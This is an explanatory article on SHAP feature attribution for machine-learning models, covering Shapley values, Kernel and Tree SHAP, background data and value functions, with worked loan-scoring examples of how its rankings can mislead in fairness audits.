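# SHAP feature attribution: how it works and how its rankings can mislead or be manipulated

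## What is a feature attribution, and what is SHAP used for?

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models. It takes one prediction, such as the score a bank's software gave a loan applicant, and assigns a share of it to each input, such as income, age or account balance. The rule for dividing the prediction comes from game theory. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to share the proceeds of a joint effort. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned it into a general tool for machine learning, and it has since become one of the most common ways to explain models that work on tables of data.

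A model here is a formula that turns an input into an output. A training program produces the formula by adjusting it until its outputs fit a large table of past cases, such as old loans and whether the borrowers repaid them. The lender then applies it to new applicants. The features are the input columns of the table, such as age, income and number of existing loans. The output is a number, often a probability, which the lender compares with a cut-off to approve or reject the loan.

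Some models are simple enough to read. A traditional credit scorecard adds a fixed number of points for each answer on the form, so anyone who has the card can work out why an application fell short. Gradient boosting models, the most common type in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, are harder to understand. They typically add up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees, and an engineer can print every tree and still not know why one applicant scored below another. Such a model is called a black box. The term also covers a model whose owner keeps the formula secret, so that outsiders can only submit inputs and see the outputs. SHAP can handle both cases because its most general version only requires the ability to run the model many times.

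*Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, distinguishes local methods, which explain a single prediction, from global methods, which describe a model's overall behaviour. The two can give different answers. Income may matter most across a bank's whole loan book, but that tells an applicant little if they were refused because of a missed payment. Lundberg and Lee noted in an early version of their work, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), that people historically considered a model interpretable only if they could briefly summarise its whole behaviour. A model made of hundreds of decision trees can't be summarised this way, so newer methods instead summarise the model's behaviour for a single prediction.

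### Reading the attributions for one loan

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, use the example of a 32-year-old with a yearly income of $50,000 and $4,000 in a current account, to whom a bank denies a loan. Suppose the bank's model puts this person's chance of repaying at 48%, while its average output for past applicants is 70%. SHAP accounts for the gap of 22 percentage points. With invented figures, the result might look like this:

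| Feature | Applicant's value | Attribution | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account balance | $4,000 | −20 points | 1 |
| Age | 32 | −7 points | 2 |
| Income | $50,000 | +5 points | 3 |

Each number in the third column is an attribution, the amount SHAP gives to a feature for this one prediction. It is positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it. The average and the attributions add up to exactly the model's output (70 − 20 − 7 + 5 = 48), which is why SHAP's full name includes the word "additive".

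To rank the features, the analyst sorts these same attributions by size, largest first, and ignores their signs. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) describe this convention in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*. Age therefore ranks above income here. The ranking alone does not show that age counted against the applicant and income in the applicant's favour, or that the balance counted for almost three times as much as age. Analysts often split a categorical feature such as race into several yes-or-no columns, one per group. Hwang and colleagues add up the attributions of those columns before ranking race. Otherwise a feature with a large total effect could appear as several small ones scattered down the list.

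Analysts rank features for a model as a whole by averaging the absolute values of each feature's attributions across many people. If they kept the signs, a feature that adds ten points for half the applicants and subtracts ten for the other half would average zero. Even with the signs removed, averaging can put a feature near the bottom of the ranking when it decides the outcome for a few people and does nothing for everyone else.

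The −20 is the balance's share of the difference between this applicant's score and an average score. A larger balance would not necessarily raise the score by 20 points. Finding the score for a balance of $10,000 requires running the model on that input.

### The model, the explained input and the background data

Every SHAP result depends on the model, the input being explained (here, the 32-year-old's application) and the background data, which are the rows SHAP compares that input with. Readers of a SHAP chart easily overlook the background data.

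They do two jobs. They supply the average from which the attributions start, the 70% in the example. They also supply stand-in values. To work out what age contributed, the method needs to know what the model's output would be without age, and most models cannot run with a blank in the input. SHAP therefore treats age as missing by putting in other people's ages, drawn from the background rows, and looking at what happens to the output. (There are several ways to choose the stand-ins, and they can lead to different attributions.)

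An attribution is thus always relative to a comparison group. If the bank uses only successful applicants as background data, the average prediction might be 85%, and the attributions for the same application and model would have to account for 37 points instead of 22. Both totals are correct for their comparison group. A reader who sees "age: −7" can't tell what the seven points are measured from without knowing who was in the background data.

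Stand-in values can also produce people who do not exist. Combining the age from one row of a household survey with everything else from another may give a five-year-old with a mortgage, a combination that never occurs even though each value is ordinary on its own. If every real person were plotted as a point in a space with an axis for each feature, the points would crowd into certain regions and leave the rest empty. Researchers call the region where real data lie the data manifold, after the geometers' word for a curved surface. The five-year-old with a mortgage is an off-manifold input, a combination of feature values that real data seldom or never contain. The manifold has no sharp boundary, so whether a rare case such as a nineteen-year-old with a mortgage counts as off-manifold depends on where one draws the line.

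The model still returns a number for the five-year-old, because a formula accepts any values. But no training case constrained that number to be sensible, and the usual accuracy tests never check it, because they too use only real cases. SHAP can nonetheless mix such numbers into a real applicant's attributions. Günther and colleagues list this sensitivity to off-manifold behaviour among the recurring criticisms of the method. Honest users may get rankings that reflect what a model does with impossible people, and anyone who wants to hide a bias could exploit the same sensitivity.

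### From Shapley to SHAP

Shapley's paper, *A Value for n-Person Games*, is about how players should split what they earn together when the amount each one adds depends on who has already joined. Roughly, Shapley's solution is to give each player the average of what they add over all possible orders of joining. SHAP applies this to a prediction by treating the features as the players and the model's output as the earnings.

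Statisticians took that step first, for linear regression. In 2001 Stan Lipovetsky and Michael Conklin used Shapley's rule to measure the importance of strongly correlated features, whose ordinary regression weights are hard to interpret. Their method needs a separate model for every subset of the features, which means 256 models for eight features and more than a million for twenty. Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko later avoided retraining by keeping one model and simulating a feature's absence with values sampled from the training data. In 2016 Anupam Datta, Shayak Sen and Yair Zick independently developed a nearly identical procedure as part of their Quantitative Input Influence framework.

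Lundberg and Lee showed that the three Shapley methods have the same form as three separately developed methods: LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one prediction, and two techniques for neural networks, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation. All six express a prediction as a starting value plus one number per feature. They then proved that only the Shapley values give explanations of this form that meet three conditions they considered desirable. The proof gave SHAP a theoretical justification that its rivals lacked, but it doesn't establish whether the three conditions capture what people mean by importance. Lundberg and Lee also offered faster ways to estimate the values and published the code.

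### Who uses SHAP, and why the ranking matters

The best count of SHAP users comes from finance. Among firms in the Bank of England survey that already used AI in 2024, 81% used some explanation method and 64% used SHAP. Only general feature-importance scores were more common, at 72%. SHAP is also used in medicine, according to Günther and colleagues, who in October 2026 still described it as one of the most widely used methods for explaining a finished model.

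How carefully people choose it is less clear. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had explained a model. About 71% had used some form of feature attribution, across 16 techniques. Roughly half said they chose their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and nearly as many because it was popular; 29% cited rigorous research behind it. Some 44% did not know how to check whether an explanation was any good, though three in four found the explanations moderately or very helpful. The sample is small and seven in ten respondents were academics, so these figures are weak evidence about practice in banks or hospitals. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of interview and survey research, reports that practitioners increasingly customise the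 output of SHAP and LIME to highlight the features most relevant to their audience. This probably makes the charts easier to read, but it also means that an outsider may receive a chart the firm has already edited.

Part of the demand for explanations comes from law. The Frankfurt finance institute SAFE notes in a white paper on credit scoring that applicants, regulators and courts have traditionally insisted on an explanation when a lender turns someone down. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation, but it does not require SHAP or any other technique.

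The ranking matters most in fairness audits. Hwang and colleagues give the hypothetical case of Ann, a 30-year-old whom a lender's model wrongly rejects. The lender runs SHAP to find out whether her age was the reason. Age is a protected feature, like race or sex, which means that a decision may not lawfully or fairly rest on it. If age ranks first, the lender may face a claim of disparate treatment, the American legal doctrine against treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. The lender has less to worry about if age ranks fifth, so it has a motive to push age down the ranking. Researchers have shown that this can be done either by building a special model or by changing the data and leaving the model as it is.

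A low rank can mislead even without tampering. A model without a column for race can still sort applicants by postcode. Where postcode and race are correlated, this may affect people in much the same way as sorting by race, but SHAP would normally attribute the result to postcode.

### The datasets that recur

Lenders and courts rarely give researchers access to their models, so most experiments on SHAP's reliability use a few public datasets. Four of these datasets appear repeatedly.

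- COMPAS is a file of criminal defendants from Broward County, Florida, whom the authorities screened in 2013 and 2014 with a commercial risk score of that name; the news organisation ProPublica compiled it, and its two-year version has 7,214 defendants, according to *Predicting Crime*, a case study by Allen Downey.
- Adult, also known as Census Income, holds about 49,000 records from 1994 US Census Bureau data, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.
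- Communities and Crime combines census, police and FBI figures from the 1990s for about 2,000 American communities, and the task is to predict the rate of violent crime.
- ACS Income, which Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Retiring Adult*, is a modern counterpart to Adult with 1.6 million records from the 2018 American Community Survey; researchers often work with a single state, as Hwang and colleagues did with the 46,144 records for Virginia.

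Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a processing mistake in the two-year COMPAS files that makes them a poor source for actual reoffending rates. The mistake matters less in an experiment that only tests whether SHAP describes a given model correctly, because that can be tested whatever data the model was trained on.

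## How does SHAP compute its numbers?

A feature's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the model's output over all possible orders of adding the features. Suppose a model has two features, A and B, and its output is 0 when both are missing, 2 with A alone, 1 with B alone and 5 with both. If A is added first, it adds 2 and B then adds 3. If B is added first, it adds 1 and A then adds 4. A's Shapley value is therefore (2 + 4) / 2 = 3, and B's is (3 + 1) / 2 = 2. The two values add up to 5, the output with both features.

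Another calculation gives the same numbers. A alone adds 2 points and B alone adds 1, so the other 2 appear only when both are present. Statisticians call this extra an interaction, and Shapley's rule splits it equally between A and B. In *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024) object that an attribution mixes a feature's own effect with its share of the interactions. In one of their examples, the output is 5 with no features, 10 with only the first, 3 with only the second and 12 with both. The second feature alone lowers the output by 2, but its half of the +4 interaction brings its attribution to zero, while the first feature gets 7. Someone who saw only the attributions would think the second feature had no effect.

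### The formula

A coalition is a subset of features that keep their values from the input being explained, while the rest are treated as missing. The value function v gives the model's output for each coalition. In the first game above, v(A) = 2 and v(A, B) = 5.

What a feature adds depends on which features joined before it, but the order in which those earlier features joined makes no difference. The standard formula therefore runs over coalitions instead of orders. For feature i in a model with M features, the attribution φᵢ is the sum, over every coalition S that does not contain i, of

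|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where |S| is the number of features in S. The square bracket holds what feature i adds to the coalition. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. There are M! orders in total. The features in S can line up in |S|! ways before i, and the remaining M − |S| − 1 features can line up in (M − |S| − 1)! ways after it. (In Lundberg and Lee's paper the formula attaches these weights to coalitions that already include i, which is a slip.)

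The loan applicant's attributions in the previous section come from the invented model outputs below, which are in percentage points. The table shows the calculation for the account balance.

| Features already known | Output without the balance | Output with the balance | Added by the balance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 54 | −16 | 1/3 |
| Age | 64 | 46 | −18 | 1/6 |
| Income | 78 | 56 | −22 | 1/6 |
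| Age and income | 72 | 48 | −24 | 1/3 |

The weighted sum of the fourth column is −20, a value that doesn't appear in the column. An attribution is an average over different comparisons, so it need not equal any one of them. In the same eight outputs, income adds 8 points when no other feature is known, but only 2 when the balance is already known.

SHAP divides the total weight equally among coalition sizes. With M features, each size gets 1/M of the total, so in this example coalitions of zero, one and two features each get a third. The empty coalition and the coalition of all the other features have the largest individual weights because each is the only one of its size, while the several coalitions of an intermediate size divide that size's weight among them.

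### What the uniqueness theorem proves

Game theorists usually justify the Shapley value by showing that it is the only division of the total payoff to satisfy four conditions. The shares must add up to the total, two players who contribute equally to every coalition must get equal shares, and a player who never adds anything must get nothing. The fourth condition is that if the same players take part in two games, each player's share in the combined game must equal the sum of that player's shares in the separate games.

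Lundberg and Lee used a different set of conditions, which they adapted from a 1985 result by the economist H. Peyton Young. They asked for three properties:

- Local accuracy: the starting value and the attributions add up to the model's output for the explained input.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the explained input gets an attribution of zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every coalition, its attribution does not fall.

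When every applicant has a value in every column, missingness has no effect, so only local accuracy and consistency constrain the attributions. Since only Shapley values have all three properties, any other way of dividing up the prediction must sometimes fail to add up or sometimes lower a feature's attribution when its contributions have risen.

The theorem applies only after someone has chosen the value function. Suppose a second analyst explains the same prediction from the two-feature model above but fills in missing features differently. The output is still 0 with no features and 5 with both, but it is now 1 with A alone and 4 with B alone. A's attribution is then 1 and B's is 4, which reverses the ranking. Both analysts have computed correct Shapley values with all three properties, so the theorem can't be used to choose between them.

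Lundberg and Lee used more than one value function. They defined SHAP by filling in unknown features with values that are likely given the known ones (conditional SHAP), then suggested a simplification that ignores this dependence (marginal SHAP) because it is much easier to compute. In their survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) say the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based explanations.

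Lundberg and Lee also tested in 2017 whether people divide credit as Shapley's rule does, using participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In one story, three men answered five, four and no questions correctly, and together they earned $5 because the group's pay depended on its best score. Shapley's rule gives them $3, $2 and nothing. The answers of the 52 participants agreed much better with SHAP than with the rival methods, as did those of 30 participants given a second story about symptoms and a sickness score. This is modest support for the rule, but it doesn't test the choice of value function. Participants could see what each man would have earned alone, whereas it isn't obvious what a bank's model should predict for an applicant whose age is missing.

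### Why exact computation is slow

The formula requires the model's output for every coalition. M features have 2^M coalitions, so twenty features have more than a million. Each coalition usually takes many runs of the model, because marginal SHAP fills in the missing features from each background row in turn and averages the outputs. With twenty features and 100 background rows, explaining the prediction for a single applicant would take about 105 million runs.

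Exact calculation is still practical for models with few features. The R function *permshap* returns exact values by default for up to eight features. With more, it samples until the estimates are precise enough and reports their standard errors.

The most widely used software is the Python library, also called SHAP. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) divides the library's methods into two groups. Some work with any model but usually look at only a sample of coalitions. Others work with one type of model, such as linear models or decision trees, and use its structure to avoid going through the coalitions one by one. By default, the library's main interface uses an "auto" setting that picks a method to suit the model, so an analyst can produce a chart without knowing which algorithm made it.

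### Permutation sampling

The simplest shortcut is to try only some of the possible orders. The program draws a random order of the features and starts with all of them missing. It switches them to the applicant's values one at a time and records how much the output changes at each step. Averaging each feature's changes over several random orders gives an estimate of its attribution. Within each order, the changes add up to the gap between the starting value and the prediction, so the estimates do too, even when they are individually inaccurate.

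The SHAP library goes through each order twice, forwards and backwards, which cancels much of the error. If income and balance interact, whichever feature joins second gets all the credit for the interaction. Income is second in one direction and balance in the other, so the average gives each of them half, as Shapley's rule requires. One forward and backward pass is therefore exact for any model whose interactions involve no more than two features at a time. Models with more complicated interactions need more passes, and the older of the library's two interfaces to this method makes ten by default. For twenty features, ten passes take 420 coalition evaluations instead of more than a million. The attributions depend on which orders the program draws, so they can vary between runs.

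### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, gets the same values from a regression. It builds a table with one row per coalition. Each feature has a column with 1 if the feature is in the coalition and 0 if it is not, and the last column holds the value function's output. Kernel SHAP then fits a linear model to this table, and the model's coefficients are the attributions.

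An ordinary regression would give the wrong answer. To recover the Shapley values, a coalition S must have the weight

(M − 1) / [C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|)]

where C(M, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. With four features, coalitions of one, two and three features have weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Very small and very large coalitions count most because they isolate features best. The former show what a feature does almost alone, and the latter show what the model loses when it is almost the only one missing. For the empty coalition and the full one the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite. In practice this means that the fit must match those two outputs exactly, which guarantees local accuracy.

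In the two-feature game, the fit has to start at 0 and reach 5, so the attributions a and b must add up to 5. The two remaining coalitions have equal weights, so the regression minimises (2 − a)² + (1 − b)². The solution is a = 3 and b = 2, the same as before. The fitted formula overestimates both single-feature outputs by 1 point because a linear formula cannot represent an interaction. LIME also fits a linear model and differs mainly in its weights, which its designers chose by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee showed that those weights do not produce Shapley values.

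With many features, Kernel SHAP runs the regression on a sample of coalitions. For a model with M features, the SHAP library evaluates 2M + 2,048 coalitions by default, enough to cover all of them when there are up to eleven features. Another default affects rankings more directly. Since version 0.47.0, released in March 2025 according to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), the program first selects ten top features and leaves the others at zero. In a model with thirty features, a zero may therefore mean only that a feature missed the top ten. Users can change this setting, but an outsider can't tell from a finished chart whether they did.

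In 2022, Chen and colleagues compared the sampling methods on three gradient boosting models for which they could calculate the exact SHAP values. On the models with 10 and 79 features, a version of Kernel SHAP that pairs each coalition with its opposite approached the exact values fastest. On the model with 280 features, methods that estimate each feature separately did better, probably because they can use fewer samples for features whose contributions barely vary.

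### Linear models

For a linear model, marginal SHAP needs no sampling. Such a model multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results, so switching a feature from its average to the applicant's value changes the output by the same amount whatever the other features are. Every order gives the same contribution, and the attribution is

b × (x − mean)

where b is the coefficient, x is the applicant's value and the mean comes from the background data. If the model adds 0.3 points for each $1,000 of income and the average background income is $40,000, an applicant with $50,000 gets 0.3 × 10 = +3 points for income. The starting value is the model's output for an average applicant. (Lundberg and Lee give the model's constant term as the starting value, but that is correct only if the coefficients times the means add up to zero.)

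Under this formula, a feature can matter to the model and still get an attribution of zero. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model that uses height and weight. A person of exactly average height and weight gets zero for both, although the model would give a taller or heavier person a different output. Likewise, an attribution near zero for age may mean only that the applicant's age is typical of the background data.

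### Tree SHAP and its two modes

Tree SHAP works on decision trees and on models that add up the outputs of many trees, including the gradient boosting models common in finance. It explains each tree separately and adds up the results. This is valid because, under the fourth of the game theorists' conditions, shares in separate games add up. Tree SHAP has two modes, which can rank the same features differently.

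For example, a model with a single tree might approve a loan (output 100) if the applicant passes both an income test and a balance test, and otherwise reject it (output 0). Of 100 past applicants, 40 passed both tests, 40 failed both, 10 passed only the income test and 10 only the balance test, so the average output is 40. A new applicant passes both tests, so the attributions for income and balance must add up to 100 − 40 = 60.

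The interventional mode computes marginal SHAP by comparing the applicant with each row of a background dataset, here the 100 past applicants. Compared with someone who failed both tests, income and balance get 50 each, because approval depends on having both of the new applicant's values. Compared with someone who failed only the income test, income gets the full 100, and compared with someone who failed only the balance test, balance does. Compared with someone who passed both, each gets 0. Averaged over all 100 rows, income and balance get 30 each.

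Larger trees work in much the same way. A mixture of the applicant and a background row reaches a given end point of the tree only if certain features come from the applicant and certain others from the background row. A short formula gives the Shapley values of such an all-or-nothing game, so the program never has to list the coalitions. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) gives the proof. The results are exact for a given tree model and set of background rows.

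The path-dependent mode needs no background data. It uses the model's stored counts of how many training rows went each way at every split. At a split on a known feature, it follows the branch that matches the applicant's value, and at a split on a missing feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the stored counts. This is meant to approximate conditional SHAP.

Suppose the tree tests income first and balance second, and that the 100 past applicants were its training data. If only income is known, the program goes down the "pass" branch, where 40 of the 50 training rows also passed the balance test, and gets an output of 80. If only the balance is known, it reaches the income test first. Half of all training rows passed that test, so the output is 50. Yet among past applicants who passed the balance test, 80% also passed the income test. The program has missed this connection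 because the balance test comes lower down. The resulting attributions are 45 for income and 15 for balance. A tree that tests balance first makes exactly the same decisions but gives the opposite result:

| Mode | Order of the tests in the tree | Income | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | Either | 30 | 30 |
| Path-dependent | Income first | 45 | 15 |
| Path-dependent | Balance first | 15 | 45 |

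Exact conditional SHAP would also give 30 and 30 here, so the differences come entirely from the shortcut. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) points out that the shortcut assumes the probabilities can be broken down along the tree's own paths. Correlated features generally violate this assumption.

Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, constructed two statistically similar trees that compute the same function, yet path-dependent Tree SHAP ranks different features first in the two trees for a substantial part of the data. They also showed that the method approximates neither marginal nor conditional SHAP, even with very large datasets. Liu and colleagues likewise proved that its results need not converge to the marginal values. Filom and colleagues, who work at a lender, note that American lenders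 must tell rejected applicants the main factors behind the decision. If a lender used path-dependent Tree SHAP to identify those factors, they could depend on how a training program happened to arrange its trees.

An analyst can use either mode without choosing it. Since version 0.47.0, the SHAP library has defaulted to the interventional mode if the user supplies background data and to the path-dependent mode otherwise. The notes for the forthcoming version 0.53.0 list no change to this default. The built-in SHAP functions of XGBoost and LightGBM, two popular gradient boosting packages, use the path-dependent mode.

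SHAP may use fewer rows of a large background table than the user expects. The documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 rows for the interventional mode, but Liu and colleagues found that the library used at most 100. Version 0.52.0, released in May 2026, logs a message when it uses only part of the table.

For XGBoost models that sort cases into two classes, the library by default explains the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of one outcome divided by the chance of the other. A 48% chance of repayment is −0.08 on this scale. Attributions in percentage points, like those in the loan example, require a different setting that works only in the interventional mode. The choice of units can affect the ranking, because the same step in log-odds is a large change in probability near 50% and a tiny one near 0% or 100%.

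### From single predictions to a global ranking

A global ranking orders features by the average size of their attributions. For a linear model, that average is the size of the feature's coefficient times the average distance of people's values from the background mean. A feature can therefore rank high because its coefficient is large or because people differ a lot on it, and the ranking does not distinguish the two.

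This matters for small groups. Suppose a linear model takes 20 points off the score of everyone in a group that makes up 5% of both the applicants and the background data. Each member of the group gets an attribution of −19 for membership and everyone else gets +1, so the average size is 1.9 points. If the group made up half of both, the attributions would be −10 and +10 and the average size would be 10, although the penalty would still be 20 points per person. In the first case, group membership would rank below an income feature that typically moves scores by 3 points, and an auditor who saw only the global ranking might think the penalty was minor.

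The average also hides interactions. In Liu and colleagues' example, the second feature's own effect cancels its share of the interaction for one person, so that person adds nothing to the feature's average even though the model used the feature both on its own and in the interaction. For tree models, the SHAP library can report these parts separately. In the two-feature game from the start of this section, it would list 2 for A alone, 1 for B alone and an interaction of 2, split equally between them. Liu and colleagues recommend reporting this full breakdown and developed an algorithm, FastPD, that computes it efficiently for trees.

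Charts that show individual people avoid part of the problem. For each feature, the library's beeswarm plot draws one dot per person, positioned by that person's attribution. The 5% group would appear as a cluster at −19, far from everyone else.

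## What does SHAP put in place of a missing feature?

A bank's model can't score an applicant whose income is blank, so SHAP replaces the blank with stand-in values. Three rules for choosing these values are common, and they can give the same feature very different attributions for the same prediction.

### The three value functions

In the formulas below, f is the model, x is the input being explained, S is the coalition and R is the set of missing features. A subscript indicates which features' values are included, so x_S contains the values of x for the features in S.

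- Baseline SHAP takes the missing values from one fixed reference input, r: v(S) = f(x_S, r_R).
- Marginal SHAP takes them from each of n background rows in turn and averages the outputs: v(S) = (1/n) × Σ f(x_S, b_R), where the sum runs over the rows b.
- Conditional SHAP averages the output over people who match the explained input on the known features: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], where E is the average over a random person X and the bar means "given that".

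Suppose the coalition contains only the applicant's age, which is 22, so income is missing. Baseline SHAP might fill in a fixed income, such as $40,000. Marginal SHAP uses the income of everyone in the background data, including 60-year-olds at the height of their careers. Conditional SHAP uses only the incomes that 22-year-olds tend to have.

Baseline SHAP needs the least computation of the three, with one run of the model per coalition, but the choice of reference can be arbitrary. In their 2022 survey of algorithms, Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model with a gender column and a reference input of all zeros. If the column codes men as 0, a man's gender gets an attribution of zero. If it codes men as 1, the attribution is −10, although the two versions of the model make identical predictions. Using the average of each column as the reference avoids this problem, but the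 model then has to score inputs with a gender value halfway between male and female.

Being able to choose the reference can also be useful. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) suggests that a lender could pick a reference person the same age as the rejected applicant. Age then gets an attribution of zero, and the attributions fall on things the applicant can change. But this would remove age from the ranking even if the model relied on it heavily, so a reader needs to know what the reference was.

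Marginal SHAP values are the average of the baseline SHAP values computed with each background row as the reference. Because marginal SHAP takes all the missing values from the same row, it preserves the relationships among the missing features and breaks only their link to the known ones. Some methods take each missing value from a separately chosen row, which breaks the relationships among the missing features too. This changes even the starting value, which is the model's average output when every feature is missing. For example, if two yes-or-no features always match and each is 1 half the time, a model that multiplies them has an average output of 1/2 on whole rows but 1/4 when each value comes from a separately chosen row.

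Sundararajan and Najmi proved that marginal and conditional SHAP give the same attributions when features are statistically independent, which they seldom are in real tabular data. If age and income were independent, for example, 22-year-old applicants would have the same distribution of incomes as all applicants, so it wouldn't matter which group SHAP drew replacement incomes from.

### Two features that are always equal

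*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) illustrates the difference with two features, X1 and X2, that are equal in every row of the data. Each is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The model returns X1 and ignores X2. For the input (1, 1), the attributions must add up to 1/2, which is the output of 1 minus the average output of 1/2.

| Known features | Marginal value function | Conditional value function |
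|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| X1 | 1 | 1 |
| X2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| X1 and X2 | 1 | 1 |

Under the marginal rule, X1 adds 1/2 whether it joins first or second, and X2 never adds anything, so the attributions are 1/2 and 0. Under the conditional rule, whichever feature joins first adds 1/2 and the other adds nothing, because the first feature's value already determines the other's. Each feature comes first in half the orders, so each gets 1/4.

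The two rules differ only when X2 is known and X1 is missing. Marginal SHAP then draws X1 from the background data and gets 0 half the time, so it runs the model on (0, 1), a combination that never occurs. This does no harm here, but such off-manifold inputs can distort the attributions of more complicated models. Conditional SHAP draws X1 from its distribution given X2 = 1, so it always gets 1.

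Now suppose a second model returns X2 and ignores X1. It treats every real person as the first model does. Marginal SHAP reverses its attributions, giving 0 to X1 and 1/2 to X2, while conditional SHAP still gives 1/4 to each. In general, exact conditional SHAP gives identical attributions to any two models that agree on all realistic inputs. So if X1 is race and X2 is postcode, a reader can't tell from the conditional attributions which model decides by race and which by postcode. One could still see the identical attributions as a strength, since the models have identical effects on people.

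### How SHAP came to use both rules

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with a conditional average, then make it workable with two optional simplifications. The first assumes that the features are independent, which replaces the conditional average with the marginal one. The second also assumes that the model is linear. The average output then equals the output for average inputs, so the method can fill in each missing feature's mean, which is baseline SHAP with the average as its reference. The 2017 paper therefore contains all three rules, one as the definition and two as approximations.

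Kernel SHAP, the paper's general-purpose method, assumes that features are independent only when it fills in missing values. Its weighted regression works with any value function. When features are correlated, Kernel SHAP therefore estimates marginal SHAP well but may estimate conditional SHAP, the quantity in the paper's definition, very badly.

The uniqueness theorem applies only once the analyst has chosen the features, the background data and the value function, as *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) points out. These choices matter especially in malware detection, where removing one feature from a program may leave something that couldn't be a real program.

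### Credit for a feature the model never uses

Sundararajan and Najmi constructed a case in which an unused feature gets half the credit. The model has two features, A and B, but ignores A and returns B squared.

| Share of the data | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| About half | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| About half | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The model's output for the explained input, (5, 5), is 25. The average output is about 2.5, so the attributions must add up to 22.5. Anyone with A = 5 also has B = 5, so either feature alone is enough to predict the output. Conditional SHAP therefore gives each feature 11.25, while marginal SHAP gives B the full 22.5 and A nothing.

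If the analyst leaves A off the list of features, B's conditional attribution doubles to 22.5, although the model is the same. Conditional attributions therefore depend on which columns the analyst includes, even columns the model doesn't use.

Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a model that predicts how far a patient's diabetes will have progressed a year later. Their dataset has 442 patients and ten features. They trained the model with Lasso regression, which sets weak coefficients to exactly zero, and it kept only body mass index (BMI), blood pressure and one blood measurement. Conditional SHAP still gave non-zero attributions to the other seven features, while baseline SHAP gave them zero. The non-zero attributions may partly result from estimating the conditional averages using only patients with exactly the same values. Few patients match exactly, and if a patient matches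 nobody on any feature, this procedure splits the credit equally among all ten. The example with A and B doesn't have this problem, because the table describes the whole population.

Conditional attributions can also have the wrong sign. In another of their examples, the model returns 100 × A + B, and the data consist of three equally common rows, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising B from 0 to 1 always raises the output by one. Yet for someone with A = 1, B's conditional attribution is about +16 when B is 0 and about −8 when B is 1. This happens because B = 0 occurs only with A = 1, so knowing that B is 0 implies that A adds 100 to the output. The marginal attributions are about −0.7 and +0.3, which match the direction of B's effect in the model.

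Giving credit to an unused feature doesn't break the rule that a player who never adds anything gets nothing. Janzing and colleagues explain that the rule applies to the value function, and the conditional value function changes when an unused but informative feature joins. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) concludes that marginal SHAP always gives zero to a feature the model doesn't use, while conditional SHAP can give it credit if it is correlated with one the model does use. The meaning of a zero therefore depends entirely on the value function, as *Null importance* (2026) also stresses.

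Sundararajan and Najmi preferred baseline SHAP. They proved that it is the only method that satisfies a list of conditions about the model itself, including that unused features get zero attribution and that changing a feature's units doesn't change its attribution. Their theorem takes the reference input as given, so it doesn't help in choosing one.

They also found that Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem is missing a condition, symmetry, which says that equal contributors get equal shares. Lundberg and Lee had treated symmetry as redundant, but a method that always adds the features in the same fixed order has all three of their properties and gives different answers from Shapley values. For example, if a model multiplies three features that are all 1 for the explained input and almost always 0 in the data, this method gives all the credit to the last feature added, whereas the Shapley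 values are equal.

### The case for each rule

Janzing and colleagues defend marginal SHAP with a causal argument that distinguishes an applicant's real income from the number in the model's income field. Real income may depend on age, education and other things, but the model's output depends only on the numbers in its fields, and anyone can change one field without changing the others. So they argue that the income field's contribution should be measured by setting it to the applicant's value and letting the other fields vary as they normally do, regardless of that value. This gives the marginal average. The argument doesn't require knowing how income and age affect each other in the real world.

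The conditional average can mix the effects of correlated features. People with high incomes tend to be older, so looking only at high earners also raises the typical age, and part of the change in output may be due to age. Janzing and colleagues concluded that Lundberg and Lee were wrong to use the conditional average in their theory, but that their software had computed the right quantity. They warned other researchers against "improving" SHAP by estimating the conditional average more accurately.

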